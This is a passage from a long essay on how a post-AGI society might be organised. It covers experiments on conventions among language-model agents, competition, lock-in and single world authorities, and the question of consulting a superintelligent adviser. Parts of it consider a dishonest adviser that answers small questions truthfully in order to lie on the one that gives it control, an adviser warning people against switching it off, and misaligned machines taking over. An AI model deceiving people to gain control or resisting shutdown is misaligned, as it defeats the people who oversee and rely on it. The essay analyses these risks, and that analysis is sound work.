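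In *The Rules of the Game* (2016), Shepsle contrasts the view that an institution's rules are given, like the rules of chess, with the view that they are part of a larger equilibrium. On the second view, a rule lasts if the people living under it have no reason to break or replace it, which answers Riker. But the problem raised by the folk theorem then returns, because the larger game will usually have many equilibria, each with its own rules. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, note that people also break and reinterpret rules, and they ask whether rules are "too wobbly a foundation" for the study of institutions.

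Atkins's Sysop would avoid Riker's objection by removing the base layer from everyone's control. If the form of society is instead left to a later vote, the result will depend partly on the voting procedure. Deciding today which questions people must settle separately, or who may put proposals to the vote, already influences the society they will end up with.

### Conventions among language models

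A group can also settle on an arrangement without voting on it, as people do with greetings and the meanings of words. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether AI agents would do the same. Most groups had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions. The instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a larger group.

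All four models reached a convention that the whole group shared, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached one. Some letters won far more often than others, although the points gave agents no reason to favour any letter. This happened even in models that had no significant preference among the letters at the outset. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, all 40 groups running on Llama 3 settled on M. The preference arose from the way agents responded to their successes and failures.

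Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions. They added committed agents, which always used the other letter, and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions in this test.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
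| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

A group of Llama 3.1 agents that initially agreed on convention Q switched to convention M without any outside pressure. With Llama 2, overturning M took two thirds of the group. Human groups in a comparable experiment changed their convention once about a quarter of the members were committed to another.

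Several follow-ups have tested how general this is. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then simulated agents from those records, because running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in large groups. In small groups, chance affected which word won. Above a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, the same word won every time. In their equations for very large groups, full agreement on either word is a fixed point, though not always a stable one. For two pairs of words, large Llama groups never reached agreement.

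These agents could all meet one another, unlike the members of most societies. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same records to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each deals only with its neighbours. In groups of 10,000, on the network with the most unequal spread of connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if scattered at random, and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions.

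A convention's stability also depends on which convention it is competing with. In one case in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed 3 per cent of a group could move it from one convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) reports that six committed agents out of 24 completely overturned a convention within 162 interactions. But in five of the models it tested, agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions because they always picked the first name on the list. They already shared this habit, so they didn't need to develop a convention. Ashery and colleagues had ruled this out by shuffling the list for each agent. Outside the laboratory, copies of one mind may often agree in this way before they communicate.

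The experiments support the claim that many arrangements could last, but they also show that some last much better than others, for reasons that are hard to see in any single agent. However, no agent had anything to lose if M replaced Q. Property and voting rights are different because some people benefit from the current arrangement and will defend it. A small minority might find such rules much harder to overturn, or much easier if its members had the weapons.

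### Players who can change the game

All these results assume a fixed list of players, options and preferences. That is reasonable for drivers choosing a side of the road, but agents who can alter their own number and preferences could change the game itself. If Ada makes two copies that agree with her, she has three votes out of five, so free copying wins every time and the cycle ends. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma edit themselves to value the other's points as much as their own, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does, and they no longer need threats or matching programs.

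A theorist could try to treat copying and editing as moves in a larger game. Nash's theorem would cover that game only if the theorist could list every possible player and option in advance, including those that depend on inventions nobody has made, and give each player a definite payoff. Someone who edits away her wish for privacy may then be content with constant surveillance that would have horrified her before, and the mathematics does not determine which judgement to use as her payoff.

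## Would competition or permanent control force one arrangement on everyone?

According to game theory, a society can have many stable arrangements, but its members may never get to choose among them. Competition could eliminate every society that does anything except grow. Or somebody could gain enough power to impose one arrangement and make it permanent.

### Agents that only want to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened the July 2025 workshop on life after AGI with a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?". In a longer version, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025), he says he thinks biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all work, but human values might still do well if AI systems worked on our behalf, much as parents can hire a guard to protect their children. He then asks whether good values would lose even if engineers had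 learned to make AI systems pursue the values people give them.

Advanced agents might lose through negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. In a race to settle space, each side may waste resources trying to arrive first, though all would rather go slower. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because every party gains from an agreement to stop.

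He is more worried about rivals who don't want to stop. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. An AI that wants to create happy people and one that wants to make paperclips both need resources first, so they can gather, bargain and fight in exactly the same way until they use those resources for their different goals.

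Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, including making paperclips, couldn't do the same without destroying what they came for. A treaty wouldn't help either, because the locust loses nothing it cares about when the galaxy burns.

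How much a 1 per cent advantage matters depends on the kind of competition. If locusts and their rivals start out equal in number, and locusts multiply by 1 per cent more in each generation, there will be about 21,000 locusts for every rival after 1,000 generations. If the two groups instead spread into separate regions of space, and locusts travel 1 per cent faster, they reach only about 3 per cent more volume. But if both head for the same galaxies and the first to arrive keeps them, the locusts get nearly all of them.

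It also matters whether a slower civilisation could defend what it already had. Carlsmith keeps meeting people who are confident that war in space favours defenders, and their confidence surprises him. One commenter on the talk put the chance that it does at about 80 per cent, and guessed that ignoring locusts would therefore lose about a fifth of the future's value.

Less exotic rivals could have an advantage too. An agent that refuses to lie, or that uses some of its resources to protect frail biological humans, could be at a disadvantage against rivals that do neither. A rival that doesn't care whether its descendants share its values also doesn't need to use resources to make sure that they do.

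The usual answer is to restrict competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locusts or by limiting reproduction, space settlement and military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but it frightens him. He compares such restriction to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The enforcers might become tyrants, or end learning and experiment.

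They would also have to deal with mild cases, because an agent that values growth for its own sake slightly more than others do may gain a slight advantage. Locusts could therefore emerge gradually without anyone deciding to make one. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes a similar process, "Systematic Alignment Decay", which could continue even if developers had aligned particular systems. The same selection pressures influence institutions, including those people might rely on to govern AI.

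### Does competition produce a single winner?

Beren Millidge doubts that fierce competition makes everything alike. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), the transcript of his talk at the second workshop, uses plankton as an example. Plankton species compete intensely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

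Carlsmith also argues that there is no single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, competition can cycle without ever settling on a winner, as majority voting can.

Millidge also thinks that competition produced many of the values we care about. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and anger at cheats. Competing AI systems might develop similar values, but they would need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, good communication and a memory of past dealings. They would also need limited computing power, because Millidge sees rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents who can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A mind that could always work this out might cooperate reliably without holding any such values.

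Equal power is the condition that matters most for humans. AI systems of similar strength might deal honestly with one another and still ignore people, much as people can be kind to their friends and still eat cattle. Millidge points out that an agent more powerful than any other may still be weaker than a coalition of the others. Such a coalition would help humans only if its members had some use for them or cared about them anyway.

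So even if competition keeps the future varied, that future may contain little that we value. Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because the locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and might be conscious if any mind that models itself is conscious. He still thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

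### Can states afford to treat their citizens well?

States have competed for centuries, so their history offers evidence on whether competition forces one arrangement on everyone. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had advantages over other kinds of political organisation. They rationalised their economies, including weights and measures, and this went with a greater capacity to wage war. But the states that survived included both republics and absolute monarchies, so selection favoured one way of dividing up territory while leaving open how rulers treated the people inside it.

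Morgan MacInnes argued at the 2025 workshop that competition between societies can also affect how their members are treated. According to Schaeffer's notes, the argument starts from the premise that a society's institutions affect both its people's welfare and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and a seemingly harmless technology can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare.

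Suppose, using invented figures, that a state survives only if it is at least 80 per cent as competitive as the strongest kind of state anyone can build. A free republic scores 10 and a police state scores 9, so both survive. Then a new technology lets police states run their economies with obedient machines, which raises their score to 15. The republic is as rich and well governed as before, but it now needs 12 to survive and still has 10, so it must copy its rival or lose. A technology that favoured republics would have the opposite effect, which may be roughly what happened when industry needed educated workers.

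Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". The premises are hard to deny, but it is difficult to show that competition is intense enough for the conclusion to follow. A state with strong natural defences or no ambitious neighbours can survive while being less competitive.

Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, spoke next and disagreed. His model came from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account give the same condition for the model's welfare-preserving equilibrium, that only two states compete.

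A simple calculation, separate from Patell's model, suggests why the number of states could matter. Suppose each state has an independent 10 per cent chance per decade of cutting welfare to get ahead, and that if one does, the others follow. Two states have an 81 per cent chance of getting through the decade without a cut, but 20 states have only a 12 per cent chance. Two states can also watch each other more easily, and each knows whom to blame for a cut.

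MacInnes and Patell can both be right, because MacInnes claimed only that competition sometimes has this effect, and Patell's result refutes the stronger claim that it always does. But even if a good equilibrium exists, two states might not reach it. A world with two leading powers may also still contain companies and AI agents that compete with them.

### A single authority

Competition would end if one authority could overrule all the others. Bostrom calls this a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligence such as Atkins's Sysop. The term doesn't imply that the authority governs well or badly.

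Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that the world is heading for a world state, a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, people and groups struggle for recognition, and without a higher authority, weapons and wars tend to become more destructive. These pressures make each stage of world politics unstable until a world state emerges. The argument depends on a human desire for recognition that designers could leave out of other minds.

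Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a much faster route, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government. It tentatively prefers a government-led project to a private one, because company boards aren't designed to control political power. If the AGI obeyed the chief executive, that person might become a dictator without the board intervening.

### How to keep a goal for a billion years

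Past rulers lost control of the future because they died and their successors wanted other things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this limit by letting institutions preserve detailed goals and competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The first step is to store the goals. An institution could do this by storing a whole mind, either an emulation or an AI system, and asking it what to do in cases that a written constitution didn't anticipate. The mind would be a digital file, which can last a very long time if somebody keeps correcting the errors.

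Finnveden gave a reader an example. Suppose each stored bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day. The institution keeps several copies of every bit, and once a day it resets them all to whatever the majority says. For a petabyte of data, which is eight million billion bits, the results are:

| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits to expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 120,000 after one day |
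| 3 | About 2 million after a billion years |
| 5 | About 0.0001 after a billion years |

With five copies, the chance of a single wrong bit in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the institution could keep the whole set at five sites. If each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed on any day, and workers replaced any destroyed site by the next day, the chance of losing all five on the same day would be about 0.04 per cent over a billion years.

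That makes 25 copies. The reader asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for backups would lose to its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats failures as independent, when a saboteur with access to every site could quickly change all 25 copies.

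The second step is to make sure the machines in charge still follow the stored goals. An AI system has to keep learning, and what it learns may gradually change its goals. The institution could therefore reload the original system from time to time and have it check its successors. The institution could also test its systems on difficult situations in advance and keep them away from any situations that produced doubtful answers.

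One critic described how lock-in could fail even with every file intact. In the critic's example, a civilisation has permanently adopted the goal of maximising happiness, and an AI system finds what looks like a proof that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The proof is wrong, but the whole civilisation shares the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so everyone accepts it and builds the wrong thing. Finnveden answered that a very cautious civilisation could forbid its AI systems to do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea. The critic replied that how much value lock-in would sacrifice then matters more than whether it is possible, because few people would want a feasible method that sacrificed 99 per cent of the future's value.

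The third step is to defend the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else and watch anyone who might become a threat. Sandberg objected that a monitor must grow with the society it watches, but a dominant institution could instead stop that society from growing. Natural disasters are a smaller problem. The worst would mainly block the sun with dust for a few years, which machines could survive by using other sources of energy.

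### What if an assumption fails?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is feasible and leave open how likely it is. Their conclusion depends on AGI, a reliable way to align it, a dominant institution that wants to last, and the absence of stronger aliens.

If people build AGI but never learn to align it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned machines would probably end up ruling the world, and those machines might preserve goals of their own. The assumption that one power would dominate is easier to doubt, and Finnveden accepts that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in.

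William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that history could become fixed even without a dominant power. Two countries could agree to make all their military and police machines enforce a treaty, if each could verify the other's machines. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anything from anyone else. Then the first division of the stars could last indefinitely, and that division might happen early. MacAskill estimates that a few hours, or even minutes, of the Sun's total output would power small probes to every star system in our galaxy and to the galaxies beyond it.

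MacAskill also imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might be less stable than it sounds, because every copy would remember being in charge and might be as unwilling to share power as Stalin was.

### From ten years to for ever

MacAskill wrote the essay to answer people who expect the effects of our actions to fade over long periods, as they mostly have until now. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly but eventually comes to rest. He thinks society will settle because the main causes of upheaval will stop. Rulers will no longer have to die, and inventions will stop disrupting society once people have made all the important ones.

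MacAskill compares society to a roulette ball that eventually comes to rest, and in his comparison society settles largely because discoveries end. If important discoveries continue for a million years, society may keep changing for that long. Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries, so it would be hard to know that the last one had been made.

MacAskill thinks a ruler could turn temporary control into permanent control. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period. Its chance of still being in power after 20 periods is 36 per cent. Those 20 periods would total 200 years if each lasted 10 years, but more than ten million years if each were twice as long as the one before.

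The result therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling. No past government has managed anything like it, and many that looked secure for a decade collapsed in the next. MacAskill expects this to change because AGI would give rulers new tools for keeping power while they were still using the old ones. This is plausible for a government with no serious rivals, but a rival with the same tools could use them to attack.

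Someone who wants to improve the future must also be able to tell which lasting effects are good. MacAskill accepts this, but points out that people who work to prevent an AI takeover already judge that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to compare, for example, a world led by the United States with one led by China. But the second comparison is harder, and someone who gets it wrong could make a bad outcome permanent. MacAskill guesses, without using a model, that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

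### How long will society stay flexible?

Most evidence that social structure is flexible comes from societies whose rulers aged, whose police needed food, and whose children grew up to disagree with their parents. The lock-in argument is strong because it explains why past arrangements didn't last and identifies technologies that could remove those causes. It is therefore much less safe to predict that no arrangement will last. The argument also supports the view that many different arrangements could last, including very bad ones.

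Competition narrows the range of possible arrangements, but not necessarily to one. An arrangement must survive its rivals unless it is powerful enough to have none. To avoid both locusts and tyrants, a society would need an authority strong enough to stop the locusts but still open to correction, and nobody has shown that such an authority would be stable.

Leitl's advice to concentrate on the present assumes that people will still be able to choose later. They won't if somebody has already made one arrangement permanent, or if competition has removed everyone who would have chosen differently. That risk is a poor reason to make our own preferred arrangement permanent first. MacAskill observes that people who fear a fascist takeover can think it reckless to leave their own values unprotected, and that fascists can make the same argument about liberals. If each side acts on this fear, they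 enter the kind of race that Carlsmith thinks agreements can stop, because every side might prefer an open future over one controlled by an enemy.

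## What could be learned from asking a far more capable mind?

People who don't want to fix their own preferred arrangement permanently could build a mind more capable than theirs and ask it how to organise society. Asking AI what to do was half of the best plan Duvenaud had heard of in 2025. How much people would learn this way depends on what they ask, because some kinds of answer are much easier to check than others, and a right answer is of little use to people who can't tell it from a mistake or a lie.

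| Question | Example | How the askers could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Will emulations outnumber human voters by 2060? | Wait, or rely on the adviser's past record |
| Does a design meet stated conditions, or can no design meet them? | Can any voting rule stop people from buying a majority by copying themselves? | Run a program that checks the proof |
| What would work on a small scale? | How should a town of 1,000 emulations run its courts? | Try it in one town |
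| What would we want if we knew more? | Would we still ban merging if we understood it? | Learn the facts and see whether we agree |
| What is best? | Which kind of society should fill the galaxy? | Nobody knows an independent check |

An adviser might refuse to name an arrangement and reply, "It depends on choices you have not made." From a reliable adviser, this would be very informative, because it would mean that neither physics nor competition forces a single arrangement on everybody, and that nobody has yet locked one in. The askers could then ask which choices matter. If the adviser said that nearly everything depends on whether they restrict copying before emulations outnumber other voters, and hardly anything on how they tax land, they would know to debate copying next. "I can't tell" would be a much less useful reply, since it could be true even if one outcome were already certain.

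### Proofs that need no trust

A proof is the safest thing to accept from an adviser you don't trust. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so you only have to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved. AI systems are already very good at producing such proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Nobody needs to read either version to know that the theorem is true, so machine-checked proofs are one way around Yudkowsky's complexity barrier.

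Designers of institutions could ask for similar results, including proofs that something is impossible. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. A far more capable mind might find hundreds of theorems like this, and each would save people from looking for something that doesn't exist. But Arrow's theorem doesn't show which condition to give up, and scholars have disagreed about that ever since.

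The weak point is the statement to be proved, which the askers may get wrong. Suppose they demand a constitution under which nobody loses their vote without consenting. A design that edits people until they consent would satisfy this condition, and its proof would pass the checker, so a person would have to notice the mistake.

Choosing the right conditions is an open-ended task, and AI systems currently do worse on such tasks than on verifiable ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" in performance between the two. When they tested whether frontier AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. These are early results from one field, and the gap may close. If it does, the askers would get better draft constitutions, but they would still find it hard to tell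 which drafts were good.

Trying a design in one town avoids some of this difficulty, because people can see whether they like the result. A local trial works poorly for an order that needs everybody to take part, such as the asteroid watch. It can also mislead, because large groups may behave differently from small ones, as the groups of language models did.

### How good are AI forecasters?

A forecaster can earn trust through a record of past forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared a team of AI systems with a team of professional human forecasters on the same questions since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores, where zero would be a tie:

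| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than a team of the best ten. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, until September 2026, when AI systems took first, second and fifth place, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes.

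AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on questions that mostly resolve within months, but this is weak evidence about how well anyone could forecast the society of 2200. The same article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters, the most accurate people in the field, judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, an advantage of eight months. A mind that could forecast 50 times further ahead than superforecasters, with the same accuracy, would still reach only about 41 years.

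A test of longer-range forecasts may be possible. Developers already test AI forecasters on snapshots of old data, as if later events had not yet happened. They could train a system only on documents written before 1900, ask it about twentieth-century politics and score its answers immediately. A good result would show skill at forecasting human history over decades, though not necessarily the future of a society of minds unlike ours.

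People who ask an adviser to help them choose between two constitutions need a forecast for each, but they will see the results only of the one they adopt. Even a badly wrong forecast for the other would never count against the adviser's record. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts, now that machines can produce accurate ones.

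### Forecasts that change the result

People also react to forecasts, especially forecasts from an adviser they trust. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Herbert Simon asked whether anyone can publish a correct election forecast if voters respond to it.

Suppose an adviser announces that a share *p* of voters will support a new constitution. The higher the forecast, the more supporters relax and stay at home, so actual support is 0.7 − 0.4*p*. If the adviser announces 60 per cent, actual support is 46 per cent, and if it announces 40 per cent, actual support is 54 per cent. A forecast comes true only when *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, so the adviser must work out how people will react to each possible announcement and then announce 50 per cent.

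Simon proved that at least one correct forecast exists whenever actual support varies continuously with the announcement. If the adviser announces 0 per cent, actual support can't be lower, and if it announces 100 per cent, actual support can't be higher. The announced and actual figures must therefore be equal at some point in that range. This is called a fixed point, and the theorem that guarantees it is related to the one Nash used, but simpler. Without continuity there may be no correct forecast. For example, if any forecast of victory cut support to 40 per cent and any other forecast raised it to 60, every announcement would be wrong about who wins.

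Now suppose that voters like to join the winning side:

| Announced support | Actual support |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 49% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 53% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% |

Here any of three forecasts would come true if announced. The constitution fails if the adviser announces 20 per cent and passes if it announces 80 per cent. The adviser is right either way, but it has chosen the outcome, so its accuracy does not protect the voters.

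Similarly, if a trusted superintelligence predicted that elections would lose their influence by 2060, officials might stop defending them, which could make the prediction come true. People consulting it would do better to ask for every forecast that would come true if announced, not just one. They could also test its skill with forecasts kept sealed until after the vote.

### Bostrom's case for deference

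In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because on most topics its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true. He applies this "principle of epistemic deference" even to the choice of values. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about which one is correct. Anyone who built today's moral views into a superintelligence would probably build in mistakes, and might prevent people from ever correcting them. Bostrom therefore prefers to give the AI a way of finding out what to value, and to leave most of that work to it.

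The principle is about what the adviser believes, but the askers hear only what it tells them. Suppose the askers would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and an honest superintelligence would do so 99 per cent of the time. If a dishonest one always lied, the askers would still do better to believe the adviser as long as the chance that it was dishonest was below about 39 per cent. But a dishonest adviser would do better to tell the truth on a thousand small questions and lie on the one that gave it control, so the askers can't decide whether to defer just by counting right answers.

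Deference also makes sense only if the question has a right answer. If equally capable minds can want almost anything, as Yudkowsky came to believe, then greater intelligence doesn't make an adviser an authority on what is best. Even if there are moral facts, people might not like them. Bostrom points out that an AI that does whatever is morally right might have to sacrifice us, for instance if the right thing were to turn all available matter into as much pleasure as possible. Asking what we ourselves would want seems less dangerous.

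### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

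The AI would have to work this out from a detailed model of people's minds. Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred's wishes might develop in many different directions, perhaps because of a decision he hasn't made.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He might agree at once, or only after years of education, or he might find it completely incomprehensible.

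In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as the number of people who share them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might count for less than a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Preventing something would need less agreement than bringing it about. In his example, our distant future selves are 80 per cent likely to place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where our extrapolated wishes are hard to predict, it should leave options open until people decide. If it could make no sense of them, it should stop safely rather than guess.

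Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point. Humankind's extrapolated wishes might be for a constitution, a legislature, another AI or no AI at all. Of the four things one could design, he proposed a procedure for choosing later, which still needs a good deal of design. He accepted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each correct by its own standard. He also changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement while revising the essay, when he realised that a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove if people must first compromise on how to remove it.

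The process could also become circular. If the people in the AI's model answered a hard moral question only by asking what their own volitions would say, nobody would work out the answer. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to model people working through the question, with all their arguments and changes of mind.

### Goertzel's aggregated volition

Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, thought this gave the AI too much freedom to overrule people. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself would reject on reflection, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie because she unconsciously reminds him of his mother. A wiser Fred would be disgusted, so by the same reasoning the marriage isn't part of his volition either. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that told him this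 kind of volition was what he really wanted.

He also thought that people grow by discovering such things for themselves, and that an AI that skipped this process would take away part of what makes them human. His alternative is based on people's current goals and beliefs. The AI would search for a single set of goals and beliefs that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. It would recalculate this set as people change.

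Goertzel conceded that his method would inherit more of humanity's faults, but programmers could try a simple version on software agents straight away. He also had a practical reason for distrusting extrapolation. In experiments, he gave a reasoning program a set of inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. The resulting set was sometimes very different from the original, even when a consistent set closer to the original existed.

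Goertzel's method leaves many settings open, including how to take the average. Suppose three people say that 10, 10 and 100 per cent of the Earth's land should be reserved for biological humans. The answer with the smallest average distance from their views is 10 per cent, the one with the smallest average squared distance is 40, and the one with the smallest maximum distance is 55. All three are reasonable ways to find the closest view. Goertzel expected people to argue over such settings, and suspected that Yudkowsky's proposal would have just as many if anyone wrote it out precisely. He is probably right, which means that both proposals leave some political decisions to whoever chooses the settings.

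### Whose values count?

Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone alive, then about six billion people, and to give the programmers no more weight than anybody else. He imagined someone called Dennis objecting that it is only fair for Dennis to own the world. Everyone else has good reason to want a rule that ignores such claims, even if they are as selfish as Dennis.

This works for people who are separate, roughly equal and slow to multiply. Copying causes the same trouble for aggregation as it does for elections. In the town with 1,000 ordinary residents and ten emulations, suppose the residents want a policy of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the emulations want 80. The average is 20.6. A week later there are 1,280 emulations, and the average is 53.7. The programmers could count only people who were alive on a certain date, but this would leave out every mind created afterwards, including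 those with the most at stake.

Yudkowsky's original weighting would also give more influence to people with stronger feelings. Someone able to edit her own mind could then gain influence over a policy by making herself care more about it. But ignoring the strength of people's wishes also has a drawback. One of Goertzel's readers pointed out that most people think it fair for something very important to a minority to outweigh a mild preference of the majority.

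Another reader asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before anyone could scan people's brains to find out what they want. That is what has happened so far. Current systems have to infer people's values from what they write and do, which provides much less information than either proposal assumed.

### Could anyone explain the answer?

A prediction only needs to be right, but people have to live under a constitution, interpret it and amend it. If an adviser's proposed constitution were at what Yudkowsky called long distance, meaning that people today would find it incomprehensible, they could not interpret or amend it without asking the adviser again. They might still accept it because they trust the adviser, but they would no longer be governing themselves in any ordinary sense.

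Yudkowsky thought that no human should claim to act on a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Yudkowsky made an exception for a superintelligence, because it would predict people better and wouldn't share our evolved tendency to interfere with other people for their supposed good.

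His distinction between warnings and instructions is useful even to people who reject that exception. When an adviser can't explain itself, people could give more weight to "don't do that, you will regret it" than to "do this". Following a false warning usually means missing one opportunity, while the harm from following a false instruction has no such limit. But the rule fails if the adviser warns against the one thing that would keep people safe, such as switching it off.

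### An adviser with something to gain

A superintelligence that advises on the organisation of transhuman society will probably have to live in that society, unlike a foreign expert who advises a country on its constitution and can go home afterwards. Its answer may determine how much computing power it gets and who is allowed to alter its goals.

In a 2004 message to the SL4 e-mail list, Yudkowsky denied that his AI would be a separate party with wishes to satisfy. He wrote that if it worked correctly, setting it in motion would be how humankind acted on its own volition. That is a fair description of success, but if the builders had made a mistake, the AI would have its own goals and would also be the one telling people what their volition was.

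Proofs and small trials are safer to rely on, because a machine-checked proof is sound even if the adviser is hostile. For questions that these can't settle, the askers could consult several advisers who would gain from different answers. Courts hear lawyers from both sides for the same reason, and researchers have started to test whether this works with AI systems.

### Can a weaker judge assess stronger debaters?

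Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers in front of a human or a weaker AI judge. The judge may be unable to find a flaw alone, but may recognise one when the opposing system points it out.

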